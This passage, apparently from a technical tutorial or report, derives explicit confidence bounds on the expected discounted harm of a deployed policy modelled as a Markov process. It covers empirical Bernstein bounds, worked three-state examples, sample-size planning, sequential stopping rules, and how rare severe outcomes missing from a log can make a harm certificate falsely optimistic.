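So the error in the value is the sum of the errors made in each state, weighted by how often the estimated process visits that state.

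The entry of (P̂ − P)V for state s is the average of V over the N sampled next states minus the expected value of V at the next state. The deployer doesn't know V, but V is fixed and doesn't depend on the sample. Its values at the N sampled next states are therefore independent draws from one distribution, and standard results about averages apply. If we regrouped the identity to have V̂ in place of V here, the argument would fail, because V̂ depends on the same draws as P̂. This dependence is the main difficulty in proving part (b).

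It also helps that the proof needs only one accurate average for each row of P, the average of V under that row's probabilities. A state with 1,000 possible next states has 999 free probabilities, and a sample may be far too small to estimate them all but large enough to estimate this average. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point. When the horizon and the desired accuracy are fixed, estimating the value can take about D times fewer draws than learning P.

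The next step applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using the variance of the numbers as well as their range. With probability at least 1 − δ/4, every state s satisfies

|(P̂ − P)V|(s) ≤ c · [ σ(V)(s) · √(log(8D/δ)/N) + span(V) · log(8D/δ)/N ],

where σ(V)(s) is the true standard deviation of V at the next state and c is a constant. Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the variance, gives a similar bound on r̂ − r.

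The right-hand side still contains σ(V) and span(V), which the deployer doesn't know. Let x stand for the unknown error ‖V̂ − V‖∞. Pananjady and Wainwright show that in every state

σ(V) ≤ 2σ̂(V̂) + 2x + c′ · span(V) · √(log(8D/δ)/N),

with a further constant c′. To get there, they first replace the true probabilities by the observed frequencies while keeping V fixed. The variance is an average squared distance from the mean, so sampling error can enter through the average or through the mean. Both effects together are at most half of the true variance plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. Moving the half to the left-hand side leaves the factor of 2 in front of σ̂. They then replace V by V̂. This changes the standard deviation by at most x, because it changes none of the numbers by more than x. (Their paper writes the 2x term as twice the error in state s itself. That is a slip, since the standard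 deviation in s depends on the errors at its next states, but the proof goes on to use only the largest error.)

The span is easier, since span(V) ≤ span(V̂) + 2x. After these substitutions, the inequality has the form

x ≤ c·B + q·x, with q = (2cγ/(1−γ)) · [ √(log(8D/δ)/N) + log(8D/δ)/N ],

where B is the expression in braces in the theorem, and c may be larger than before. The unknown error now appears on both sides. If q is at most 1/2, subtracting q·x from both sides gives x ≤ 2c·B, which is the theorem.

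This rearrangement is the reason for the condition on N. If q is 1 or more, the inequality holds for every x and gives no bound. For q to be at most 1/2, √(log(8D/δ)/N) must be smaller than about (1−γ)/(4cγ), so N must be at least of order γ²·log(8D/δ)/(1−γ)². Replacing V by V̂ can misstate the standard deviation by up to x in every state, and these errors can add up over the horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. The sample has to be large enough to shrink their sum to a fraction of x.

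An estimate can be accurate even when q is above 1. Pananjady and Wainwright show that a sample of this order is unavoidable in general when harm scores are noisy, but they suspected that a smaller sample would be enough when scores are exact. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed this with a guarantee that holds once N is of order 1/(1−γ), up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues' version of the proof treats the vector of standard deviations as the harm scores of a new process. The error in the value of that process obeys the same kind of inequality, which involves another vector of standard deviations, so the step can be repeated. Each round multiplies what remains by a small factor. The guarantee also has an unspecified constant, so the deployer still can't compute a numerical error bound from it.

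### Putting numbers on the constants

Theorem 1(a) has the same gap. It guarantees that c₁ and c₂ exist but gives no values for them. In the example, the bound is 0.0145 if c₂ is 1 and 0.145 if c₂ is 10, and the deployer cannot determine from the theorem which to report.

Khamaru and colleagues derived a later bound with explicit numbers in most places, but the deployer also needs explicit values for two functions that describe the accuracy of the underlying estimator. Computing the bound also requires setting aside part of the sample to estimate how errors spread through the process. For three states, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, the bound's conditions require at least 268,000 draws per state.

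For exact harm scores, a more efficient method follows the proof above but replaces Bernstein's inequality with a version that already contains the observed variance. The resulting bound is derived from published inequalities but is not itself a published theorem, so every step appears below.

The main ingredient comes from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent draws of a quantity Z between 0 and 1, and let v be their sample variance, with divisor n−1. Then with probability at least 1−δ

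E[Z] − average(Z₁, …, Zₙ) ≤ √(2v·log(2/δ)/n) + 7·log(2/δ) / (3(n−1)).

The factor 7/3 in the last term is 1/3 plus 2. If the variance were known, the factor would be 1/3. Estimating the variance from the same sample can slightly understate the standard deviation, and allowing for this adds the 2. Estimating the variance also changes log(1/δ) to log(2/δ), because the variance estimate can now fail as well as the mean estimate.

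**Step 1: bound the error in each row.** For each state, take the N values V(next state), subtract the smallest entry of V and divide by span(V), so that they lie between 0 and 1. Apply the inequality once to these numbers and once to 1 minus these numbers, to cover errors in both directions. With D states this makes 2D applications. Giving each a failure probability of δ/(2D) turns log(2/δ) into

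ℓ = log(4D/δ).

Undoing the rescaling, we get with probability at least 1−δ, for every state at once,

|(P̂ − P)V| ≤ a·σ̂(V) + b·span(V), where a = √(2ℓ/(N−1)) and b = 7ℓ/(3(N−1)).

The bound has N−1 under the root because σ̂ divides by N, as in Pananjady and Wainwright's definition, while Maurer and Pontil's sample variance divides by N−1. Chen and colleagues also state the inequality in this form. The deployer doesn't need to know V for this step, because the rescaling happens only in the proof.

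**Step 2: pass from rows to values.** With exact harm scores the error identity is V̂ − V = γĜ(P̂ − P)V. All entries of Ĝ are nonnegative, so in every state

|V̂ − V| ≤ γĜ[ a·σ̂(V) + b·span(V) ].

**Step 3** replaces V with V̂. The standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, and numbers that all lie between −x and x have a standard deviation of at most x, so σ̂(V) ≤ σ̂(V̂) + x. As before, span(V) ≤ span(V̂) + 2x. Pananjady and Wainwright's factor of 2 in front of σ̂ doesn't arise, because the inequality in step 1 doesn't contain the true variance.

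**Step 4: solve for x.** Each row of Ĝ adds up to 1/(1−γ), so

x ≤ γa‖Ĝσ̂(V̂)‖∞ + γb·span(V̂)/(1−γ) + γ(a + 2b)·x/(1−γ),

and collecting the terms in x gives

‖V̂ − V‖∞ ≤ [ γa‖Ĝσ̂(V̂)‖∞ + γb·span(V̂)/(1−γ) ] / [ 1 − γ(a + 2b)/(1−γ) ],

provided that the denominator is positive. Chance enters only in step 1 and the rest is algebra, so the bound fails with probability at most δ.

The denominator depends only on N, D, γ and δ, so the deployer can check whether it is positive before drawing any samples. With three states and δ = 0.05, this requires N to be at least 1,309 when γ is 0.9 and about 112,000 when γ is 0.99. A horizon ten times as long therefore needs nearly a hundred times as many draws, consistent with the factor 1/(1−γ)².

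If the harm scores are themselves estimates, with an error of at most e in every state, the numerator gains a term e/(1−γ).

### The three-state example

In the example, D = 3, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Then ℓ = log 240 = 5.48, a = 0.0331 and b = 0.00128. The data supply ‖Ĝσ̂(V̂)‖∞ = 0.4018 and span(V̂) = 0.9992. The two terms of the numerator are

0.9 × 0.0331 × 0.4018 = 0.0120 and 9 × 0.00128 × 0.9992 = 0.0115,

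and the denominator is 1 − 9 × (0.0331 + 0.0026) = 0.679. The error is at most 0.0235/0.679 ≈ 0.035.

A bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range R of V, shows how much the variance contributes. Each row error is at most R·√(log(2D/δ)/(2N)), which is 0.0155·R here, and summing over the horizon multiplies this by γ/(1−γ) = 9. Before seeing any data, the deployer knows only that the values lie between 0 and 10, so R = 10 and the error bound is 1.39, which is larger than any value in the process. The deployer can improve on this by replacing R with span(V̂) + 2x, which is at least span(V), and solving for x as in step 4.

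| Method | Error bound for all states |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, prior range of 10 | 1.39 |
| Hoeffding, estimated span | 0.19 |
| Empirical Bernstein, as derived above | 0.035 |

Estimating the span shrinks the error bound by a factor of seven, and using the variance shrinks it by about another factor of five. The variance helps because Hoeffding's inequality allows for next states spread over the whole range, while 99% of the draws from ordinary work lead back to ordinary work.

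### Keeping the bound state by state

A single ε of 0.035 is more than four times the estimated value of ordinary work. Much of it comes from the risky step, whose future is the least predictable. The deployer can avoid charging this to the other states by not taking the maximum over states until it is needed. Steps 2 and 3 bound the error in each state s by

ε(s) = γa·(Ĝσ̂(V̂))(s) + γb·span(V̂)/(1−γ) + γ(a + 2b)·x̄/(1−γ),

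where x̄ = 0.0346 is the bound on the largest error. Only the standard-deviation term differs between states.

| State | Standard deviation | Span | Using V̂ for V | ε(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.0034 | 0.0115 | 0.0111 | 0.0260 |
| Risky step | 0.0120 | 0.0115 | 0.0111 | 0.0346 |
| Harm | 0.0031 | 0.0115 | 0.0111 | 0.0257 |

The bound for ordinary work falls from 0.035 to 0.026 with the same data and confidence level. Adding ε(s) to the estimate and rounding up gives the certificate, which the deployer could write as follows.

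*Assume that the next state depends only on the current one of the three recorded states; that the policy and its surroundings do not change; that the harm scores are exactly 0, 0 and 1; and that the deployer drew 10,000 independent next states from each state, having fixed this number and the states in advance. Then, with probability at least 95% over the draws, the expected discounted harm at γ = 0.9 is at most 0.0341 from ordinary work, at most 0.1318 from a risky step and at most 1.0329 from the harm state.*

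The certificate separates the states well enough to be useful. The estimated harm from a risky step is 0.0971, and the deployer can rule out that ordinary work is even half as harmful. But the certified harm level for ordinary work is four times its estimate, and little of that excess comes from the standard deviation.

The column for using V̂ in place of V is the easiest to reduce. Step 3 allows errors at the next states to add a full x to the standard deviation. An error shared by all next states adds nothing, however, because a standard deviation ignores a constant shift. When the sample from a state contains only two different next states, with shares p and 1−p and errors of at most ε₁ and ε₂, the errors can add no more than

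√(p(1−p)) · (ε₁ + ε₂).

For ordinary work, p is 0.01 and this comes to 0.0995 × (0.0260 + 0.0346) = 0.0060, compared with the 0.0346 allowed in step 3. The bound on the span can be tightened too. Harm is never negative, so V is at least zero and span(V) is at most the largest certified level, 1.0329.

The deployer can put these smaller allowances back into the inequality of step 2, get smaller errors, and repeat. One more pass gives 0.0171, 0.0259 and 0.0166 for the three states, and after a few more the numbers stop changing. Every pass is algebra based on the same event in step 1, so it uses no additional δ.

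| State | Estimate | Certified level | Certified level after repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.0080 | 0.0341 | 0.0245 |
| Risky step | 0.0971 | 0.1318 | 0.1223 |
| Harm | 1.0072 | 1.0329 | 1.0232 |

The passes can also help when the sample is too small for step 4. With 1,000 draws per state, the denominator is negative and the formula gives no bound. But V and V̂ both lie between 0 and 10, so the passes can start from an error bound of 10. The bound settles at about 0.19 for ordinary work. That is too large to be very useful, but it shows that the minimum of 1,309 draws comes from the crude allowance in step 3.

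Errors in the harm scores also widen the bound. With the limit of 0.0003 from the earlier human-review example, the single bound rises from 0.035 to 0.039. Because that limit holds with only 95% confidence, confidence in the whole certificate falls to 90%, unless the deployer raises the confidence of both parts to 97.5%.

### How conservative the bound is

Since we know the true process in the example, we can compare the bound with the errors that would occur. The standard error of V̂ is approximately 0.0008 for ordinary work and 0.0030 for a risky step. Even after the repeated passes, the bounds are 0.0164 and 0.0252, or about 20 and 8 standard errors. Khamaru and colleagues simulated a two-state process a thousand times per setting, and their computed error bound also stayed well above the true error throughout.

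Dropping the terms that shrink like 1/N, as they suggest one could, would be a mistake for a certificate of rare harm. About 14% of the time, 10,000 draws would miss a direct route from ordinary work to harm with probability 0.0002, yet that route would raise the value of ordinary work by 0.0018, more than two standard errors. The span term allows for such routes, and it makes up 0.0115 of the 0.0164.

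The bound also adds the absolute errors of all states, as if every row of P̂ were wrong in the most harmful direction. Independent errors partly cancel, and the analysis by Khamaru and colleagues includes this effect. In the example, accounting for the cancellation would lower the total for a risky step only from 0.4018 to 0.333.

Step 1 can use a tighter inequality without changing the rest of the derivation. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a result of Gao and Zhou that replaces n−1 with n in the last term, which makes no practical difference at this sample size. *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Bounds for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables* (2025) notes that Maurer and Pontil's interval stays slightly too wide even with unlimited data, and cites newer inequalities without this defect. The defect adds only about 7% to the standard-deviation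 term in the example. For ordinary work, an inequality with a smaller 1/N term would help far more.

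## How much data a useful bound needs

The example certificate used 10,000 draws from each state because that was a convenient number. In practice, the deployer has to choose the number of draws per state, N, before collecting the data. If N is too small, the error bound can be valid but too large to be useful.

### Planning the sample

The explicit bound for exact harm scores contains two quantities that can be computed only from the data, ‖Ĝσ̂(V̂)‖∞ and the span of V̂. To plan how much data to collect, the deployer guesses their values and solves for N. Using the true values from the running example as the guesses, with δ = 0.05, gives the following numbers of draws from each state.

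| Target for the error bound | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,030 | 172,000 |
| 0.01 | 42,600 | 935,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.73 million | 31.5 million |

At γ = 0.9, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 requires about 11 times as many draws, and reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 requires 41 times as many. Below about 9,200 draws, the span term is larger than the standard-deviation term. It shrinks like 1/N, so a tenfold smaller error requires roughly ten times as many draws. Beyond that point the standard-deviation term dominates. It shrinks like 1/√N, so the increase in draws required for each further tenfold reduction approaches a factor of 100.

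A wrong guess makes the bound larger or smaller than planned, but it doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the deployer computes the final bound from the data. A small pilot sample can supply the guesses, but the certificate should then use fresh draws. If it reused the pilot data, N would depend on the certificate's own data and would no longer be fixed in advance.

Part (b) of Theorem 1 by Pananjady and Wainwright describes how the error depends on the process in general. Let G = (I − γP)⁻¹ be the matrix of expected discounted visits in the true process. Under the same condition on N as in part (a), with probability at least 1−δ,

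‖V̂ − V‖∞ ≤ c₂ · { √(log(8D/δ)/N) · [ γ‖Gσ(V)‖∞ + ρ/(1−γ) ] + (log(8D/δ)/N) · γ·span(V)/(1−γ) }.

This formula can't be used to calculate a sample size because the constant c₂ is unspecified, but it does show how the sample size scales. When N is large, the number of draws needed grows with the square of the ratio of the bracket to the target error.

The ρ term can easily dominate. Even if the deployer knew every transition probability, estimating the value of a single state to within ε would take on the order of 1/((1−γ)²ε²) noisy harm scores. For example, if a state always returns to itself and its scores are 0 or 1 with equal probability, then at γ = 0.9 it takes 250,000 scores to bring the standard error of its value down to 0.01. When harm is rare, the scores vary much less, so the deployer should plan with their actual standard deviation instead of the maximum of 1/2.

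### Why part (b) needs a different proof

Since part (b) contains the true G, its proof has to regroup the error identity as

V̂ − V = G(r̂ − r) + γG(P̂ − P)V + γG(P̂ − P)(V̂ − V).

The first two terms are averages of independent draws, as in part (a). The last term is difficult because V̂ and P̂ come from the same draws.

The total error in a row of P̂ is of order √(D/N). Using it to bound the last term would require N to be at least of order D/(1−γ)², about D times what the theorem requires.

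Pananjady and Wainwright avoid the factor D with a leave-one-out argument. For each state s, they replace row s of P̂ with the true row of P and consider the value V̂⁽ˢ⁾ of the resulting process, with the true harm scores. V̂⁽ˢ⁾ can't be computed, because the true row is unknown, but it is used only in the proof. It doesn't depend on the draws from s, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the effect of the errors in row s on V̂⁽ˢ⁾ − V without any factor D. V̂ and V̂⁽ˢ⁾ come from matrices that differ only in row s, and a formula for how the inverse changes when one row changes shows that they are close. The remaining term is a small multiple of the unknown error ‖V̂ − V‖∞, which moves to the left-hand side as in part (a).

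### How the horizon enters

Write H for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). Pananjady and Wainwright compare three predictions for a three-state process of their own with exact rewards.

| Analysis | Error grows like | At γ = 0.99 | Relative sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction of the Bellman equation | H² | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Worst case over all processes | H^1.5 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Theorem 1(b) for this process | H | 100 | 1 |

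The contraction argument bounds the error in each estimated average by an amount proportional to H, because values can be as large as H, and then adds up that error over H steps.

The worst-case analysis uses a limit on the total variance across the steps of a run. If each step's harm score is between 0 and 1, the total harm over H steps is between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H². This averages to a variance of at most order H per step, or a standard deviation of order √H. Adding up the standard deviations over H steps gives at most order H^1.5.

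Many processes are easier than the worst case. In the running example, the span stays near 1 however long the horizon is. ‖Gσ(V)‖∞ is 0.40 at γ = 0.9, 1.54 at γ = 0.99 and 12.97 at γ = 0.999, so its growth comes closer to being proportional to H as γ increases. The worst case at γ = 0.99 is of order 1,000, compared with 1.54 here.

Pananjady and Wainwright simulated a two-state process to test the predicted dependence on the horizon. State 1 has reward 1, and the process stays there with probability p = (4γ−1)/(3γ) and otherwise moves to state 2, which it never leaves. State 2 has reward 1 − (1−γ)^α, where α, between 0 and 1, sets the difficulty. At γ = 0.99, the values of the two states differ by 75 when α = 0, where state 2 has reward 0, and by only 0.75 when α = 1, where it has reward 0.99.

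In theory, the error is proportional to H^(1.5−α), where H is the horizon, so plotting it against H on logarithmic axes gives a line of slope 1.5−α. An experiment tested this for α = 0, 0.5 and 1 over a range of discount factors, using 10,000 samples from each state and averaging the error over 1,000 trials. The fitted slopes agreed well with the prediction. In the hardest case, α = 0, a horizon ten times as long makes the error about 32 times as large, and the deployer would need 1,000 times as many samples to keep the error constant. In the easiest case, α = 1, the error becomes about three times as large, and the deployer would need ten times as many samples.

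### What no estimator can improve

A deployer might hope that a cleverer estimator would need less data. Pananjady and Wainwright's Theorem 2 limits that hope. It applies when γ is at least 1/2 and N is at least of order log(D/2)/(1−γ). For any estimator, some process with rewards of size at most r_max and reward noise at most ϱ has an expected error of at least

c · √(log(D/2)/N) · [ r_max/(1−γ)^1.5 + ϱ/(1−γ) ].

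The plug-in estimate attains this bound up to a constant factor, so no method can improve on its exponent of 1.5, its 1/√N rate or its logarithmic dependence on the number of states across all processes with bounded rewards.

The same two-state process shows where the exponent comes from. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0, p is about 0.9966, and estimating it from 10,000 draws gives a standard error of about 0.0006. If p were lower by that amount, the value of state 1 would fall from 75 to about 72. No estimator can reliably distinguish the two cases from the data, so each must have an error of this order in at least one of them. The logarithm comes from placing D/2 copies of the process side by side and changing p in only one, because the estimator then has to find the altered copy.

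The second part of Theorem 2 covers processes in which the standard deviation of V at the next state never exceeds a level ϑ. The lower bound is of order √(log(D/2)/N) · (ϑ + ϱ)/(1−γ), provided the class also includes processes with a large enough span. The plug-in estimate doesn't always attain this bound, because its error can also depend on the span. A median-of-means estimate removes that dependence, which matters when harm is rare but severe.

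With exact scores between 0 and 1, the worst case requires about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) draws from each state, up to constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues proved that the plug-in estimate achieves this for every accuracy ε up to 1/(1−γ), the largest possible value. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives ten billion draws. The running example needs 935,000 for the same target, so a deployer who plans for the worst case could give up on a feasible evaluation.

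A worst-case limit leaves open how hard the deployer's own process is. Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues (2020), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning Optimal?*, proved a lower bound for each individual process. An estimator that ignored the data and always returned the correct values of one process would be perfect on that process, so a lower bound for a single process has to exclude such guesses. They do this by requiring the estimator to work on the given process and also on a similar one, chosen to be as hard as possible to tell apart from it. With exact rewards, the expected error on at least one of the two is then at least of order γν/√N, where

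ν = max over s of √( Σⱼ G(s, j)² · σⱼ(V)² ).

Unlike ‖Gσ(V)‖∞, ν adds variances instead of standard deviations, which accounts for the cancellation of independent errors.

With the 0.333 found earlier for the running example at γ = 0.9, about 900 draws from each state reduce the largest standard error to 0.01. If the errors were exactly normal, covering all three states with 95% confidence would take about 5,100 draws from each. The explicit bound requires 42,600, about eight times as many, because its guarantee holds at a finite sample size and allows for rare transitions the sample may have missed.

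An estimator that is optimal in the limit of unlimited data may not be good at realistic sample sizes. Khamaru, Pananjady and colleagues also tested temporal difference learning, which adjusts its estimates a little after every draw instead of solving the linear equations. The average of its successive estimates attains the lower bound as N grows without limit if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. But in simulations with N equal to 8/(1−γ)² and 8/(1−γ)³, its error grew faster with the horizon than the lower bound did for all three kinds of step size they tried.

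They designed a variance-reduced version that matches the lower bound up to logarithms once N is of order 1/(1−γ)³. Li, Lan and Pananjady (2021), in *Accelerated and instance-optimal policy evaluation with linear function approximation*, point out that the method needs that many samples in each round, on the order of a million at γ = 0.99. With a few thousand states, solving the equations directly is simpler.

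### An interval built from the covariance

In their 2022 paper on early stopping, Khamaru and colleagues estimate the quantity behind this lower bound and turn it into a computable interval. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of R + γZV, where R holds one sampled harm score from each state and ZV holds the value of one sampled next state from each. The matrix that governs the difficulty is

Σ* = G Σ Gᵀ.

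Σ describes the noise in a single step, and multiplying by G on both sides accounts for how this noise accumulates along a run. The square root of the largest diagonal entry of Σ* is the standard deviation that determines the sup-norm error. When the harm scores are exact, this standard deviation equals γν.

They estimate the three factors from different data. The main set of n draws from each state yields V̂ and an estimate of Σ, and two held-out sets yield separate estimates of G, one for each side of the product. They conjecture that one held-out set would be enough and that only their proof requires two.

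Let m̂ be the resulting estimate of the largest diagonal entry. Then with probability at least 1−3δ, the error in every state is at most

2√6 · φ_f · √(m̂/n) + 2φ_s/n + 6φ_f · (R_max + γ‖V̂‖∞) · √log(8D/δ) / ((1−γ)(n−1)).

(The published formula omits φ_f from the last term, although it appears there in the proof.) The deployer still has to supply three inputs. R_max is the largest possible deviation of a sampled harm score from its mean, which is at most 1 for scores between 0 and 1. The other two, φ_f and φ_s, describe the accuracy of the estimator that produced V̂. For the variance-reduced method, φ_f is of order √log(D/δ), but the deployer can't compute the interval without an explicit constant.

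The sample sizes are explicit, so we can test them. Each held-out set contains

n_h = 2⌈32·log(8D²/δ)/(1−γ)²⌉

draws from every state. For three states and δ = 0.05, this is about 46,500 at γ = 0.9 and 4.65 million at γ = 0.99. The lemma behind the formula needs a little less than half as many. Khamaru and colleagues describe the held-out sets as typically very small next to the main set, and the main set is indeed larger, since it must contain at least 192·φ_f²·log(8D²/δ)/(1−γ)² draws. For 95% confidence in the final interval δ has to be 0.05/3, and with φ_f = 1, the smallest value the theory permits, the three sets then add up to the 268,000 draws mentioned earlier. At γ = 0.99 the total is 26.8 million.

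Even φ_f = 1 is too optimistic. If the errors were normal and as small as the lower bound permits, φ_f would have to be about 2.4 at this confidence level, and the main set at γ = 0.9 would need about 920,000 draws.

In the running example, the interval is V̂ ± 0.0046 with 268,000 draws, exact harm scores, and φ_f and φ_s both set to 1. The explicit bound in the preceding section gives 0.0029 from the same number of draws and has no unknown inputs, so the simpler method is better for a small process.

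The covariance approach helps more when many states contribute to the error. If 100 states contribute equally, the sum of their standard deviations is ten times the square root of their summed variances, so an interval that accounts for errors cancelling across states could be far narrower.

### Stopping when the bound is small enough

A deployer who has no good guess for the process may prefer to collect data until the bound reaches the target. With an ordinary 95% bound, this raises the chance of a false certificate, because each check gives the bound another chance to fail. If the deployer drew five separate batches and each bound failed with probability 5%, the chance of at least one failure would be 23%. Repeated checks on a growing sample share data, so the chance rises more slowly.

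The deployer is also more likely to stop when the estimate understates the harm. In the running example, suppose that by chance too few risky steps in the sample lead to harm. Then the estimated value of a risky step and its estimated standard deviation are both too low. The low standard deviation makes the error bound smaller, which makes stopping more likely.

Khamaru and colleagues solve this with a procedure called EmpIRE (Empirical Instance-optimal Markov Reward Evaluation). The deployer sets a target error ε and a total failure probability δ. In round m, the procedure extends the main set to

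N_m = 2^m · 32 · φ_f² · log(4D/δ_m) / (1−γ)²

draws from each state, with δ_m = δ/(3·2^m), and enlarges the held-out sets slightly. It then recomputes the estimate and the error bound from all the data so far, and stops if the bound is below ε.

Shrinking δ_m each round keeps the overall failure probability below δ despite the repeated looks. The bound in round m fails with probability at most 3δ_m = δ/2^m. For δ = 0.05, the rounds receive 0.025, 0.0125, 0.00625 and so on, which add up to at most 0.05 over any number of rounds. With probability at least 95%, all the bounds are correct at once, including the one at which the procedure stops. The intervals widen only modestly because δ_m appears only inside a logarithm. In the tenth round, log(4D/δ_m) for three states is 13.5, compared with 6.6 for a single look, which widens the interval by a factor of about 1.4. Up to constants and logarithms,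 EmpIRE uses no more data than a procedure that is given the true error and stops at the right moment.

The simulations mentioned earlier, in which the error bound stayed well above the true error, tested EmpIRE on the two-state process with discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99 and a target error of 0.1. The difficulty parameter α was 1 or 1.5, both easy settings. EmpIRE needed up to about 1,000 times less data than the worst-case sample size at the longer horizons.

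The factor of 1,000 depends on the constants and batch sizes used. Without constants, the worst-case size 1/(ε²(1−γ)³) is 100 million draws at γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.05, the first round of EmpIRE as stated already takes at least 9.2 million draws from each of the two states, including held-out sets, which would limit the reduction to a factor of 11. A factor of 1,000 requires either including the worst-case figure's own constants or using smaller batches than those stated. For easy processes, the minimum batch size rather than the difficulty of the process determines how many draws are needed.

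A deployer who wants the guarantee exactly as stated should also skip the first two rounds, because for three states and δ = 0.05 their main sets are smaller than the theorem behind the interval requires. The third round's main set is large enough.

Dividing δ among the looks works with any bound, including the explicit one. Suppose the deployer of the running example, at γ = 0.9, schedules a first look at 5,000 draws from each state and doubles the sample for each later look. If the observed frequencies match the true probabilities, the bounds are as follows.

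| Draws from each state | Failure probability for this look | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.025 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.0125 | 0.044 |
| 20,000 | 0.00625 | 0.024 |
| 40,000 | 0.0031 | 0.014 |
| 80,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0090 |

With a target of 0.01, the deployer stops at 80,000 draws, slightly less than twice the 42,600 that perfect planning would have required. A single planned look at 80,000 draws would have given a bound of 0.0064.

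Because all the scheduled bounds hold simultaneously, the deployer may stop at any of these looks for any reason, such as a budget cut or an alarming estimate. The schedule must be fixed in advance, and no part of δ is set aside for an unscheduled look, such as one at 30,000 draws. A deployer who wants to check the bound after every step needs a confidence sequence instead.

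## Rare but severe harm

The worst outcome in the running example causes one unit of harm and happens about once in a thousand steps. Deployers worry more about outcomes that are far rarer and far worse, such as an agent deleting a customer's database. Such an outcome can account for most of the expected harm without ever appearing in the data.

### A sample that misses the worst outcome

Suppose each step of ordinary work in the running example also has a 0.00001 chance of leading to a severe outcome, a state with a harm score of 1,000, after which the deployer shuts the model down and the run moves to an end state. At γ = 0.9, this raises the value of ordinary work from 0.0080 to 0.0971. More than 90% of the expected harm then comes from an event that happens on average once in 100,000 steps of ordinary work.

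If a simulator draws 10,000 next states from ordinary work, the chance that none of them is the severe outcome is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 0.90. In that case the plug-in estimate stays near 0.0080, a twelfth of the true value of 0.0971. If one draw is the severe outcome, that outcome's estimated probability is 0.0001, ten times too high, and the estimate for ordinary work rises to about 0.90. The average estimate over many samples is roughly right, but no single sample of this size gives an estimate near the true value.

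The explicit error bound still works under generative sampling. The simulator also starts runs from the severe state, so the data contain its harm score, and the span of V̂ is 1,000 even if no draw from ordinary work leads there. With five states and δ = 0.05, the standard-deviation term is 0.0125 and the span term is 12.6. The error bound is 19, and repeated passes lower it to about 13.6 for ordinary work. That is 140 times the true value and too high to justify approving a policy, but it correctly reflects that 10,000 draws can't rule out a dangerous route to the severe state.

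### The error really does grow with the span

A sharper analysis can't remove the span from the plug-in estimate's error. In their Proposition 1, Pananjady and Wainwright show that for any span ζ, sample size N and number of states D, there is a process with exact rewards in which the expected error is at least

c · γζ/N,

where c is a universal constant. The standard deviation of V in this process is so small that, divided by √N, it is at most of order ζ/(N√D). A bound based on the standard deviation alone would therefore be too small when D is large.

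The process consists of D/3 copies of a three-state process. In each copy, the start state jumps with probability q = 10/(ND) to a state of value ζ, and otherwise moves to a state of value 0. N draws from any one start state will probably include no jumps, but the draws from all D/3 start states include 10/3 jumps on average, so the chance of at least one is about 96%. A start state with an observed jump gets an estimated jump probability of at least 1/N, although the true probability is only 10/(ND). Its estimated value is then at least γζ/N, and with many states nearly all of that is error. Pananjady and Wainwright also prove an upper bound of the same order, up to a logarithm in D.

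The estimation error in this proof is an overestimate, but a certificate mainly has to guard against underestimates, which can be just as large. If a start state jumped with probability 1/N, its sample would contain no jump 37% of the time, and the estimate would then be too low by γζ/N.

They conjecture that a long horizon can multiply the error by a further 1/(1−γ). This happens in the example with the severe outcome, where ordinary work repeats the gamble about ten times per run and a single hit in the sample causes an error of 0.80, compared with a γζ/N of 0.09.

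### A log with no row for the severe outcome

A real log contains only the states the process visited. Suppose a log holds 10,000 transitions from each of the three original states and none to the severe outcome. The deployer computes a span of 0.9992 and gets the old certificate, which bounds the harm from ordinary work by 0.0341 with 95% confidence. The true value is 0.0971. About 90% of logs of this size would lead to this false certificate, although the procedure is supposed to fail at most 5% of the time.

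The formula fails because the deployer broke its conditions, which require a list of states fixed in advance and samples from every state on it. Even a log ten times as long would still have a 37% chance of missing the severe outcome, and the formula would give an even smaller error bound.

The classical Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of the states missing from a log, using the share of observations whose state appeared only once. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, note that this estimate is biased for a Markov sequence and develop a version that corrects for the dependence between nearby steps. Even a perfect estimate of this probability would not measure how harmful the unseen states are.

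### Declaring the worst in advance

The deployer can repair the certificate by listing the possible severe outcomes before looking at the log and setting a cap M on the total harm that any of them can cause from the moment it occurs. The deployer then needs the log only to bound the probability of these outcomes.

An event with probability p has a (1−p)^N chance of never occurring in N independent trials. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N and is known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to certify reinforcement learning policies, where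 about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%.

If each step leads to an unseen severe outcome with probability at most u, the outcome adds at most

γuM / (1−γ)

to the value of any state. In the example u is 0.0003 and M is 1,000, so the addition is 2.7.

That calculation assumes that only ordinary work can lead to the severe outcome. If all three states can, the deployer needs a limit for each and must reserve part of δ for the original bound. Splitting δ equally between the two parts gives u = log(3/0.025)/N, or 0.00048, which adds 4.31. The split also raises the original certified level for ordinary work to 0.038, so the total is 4.35. This is 45 times the true value, but unlike 0.0341 it is valid. It is also about a third of what the explicit bound gave under generative sampling, because that bound's span term allows for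 a missed probability of about 14/N instead of 4.8/N.

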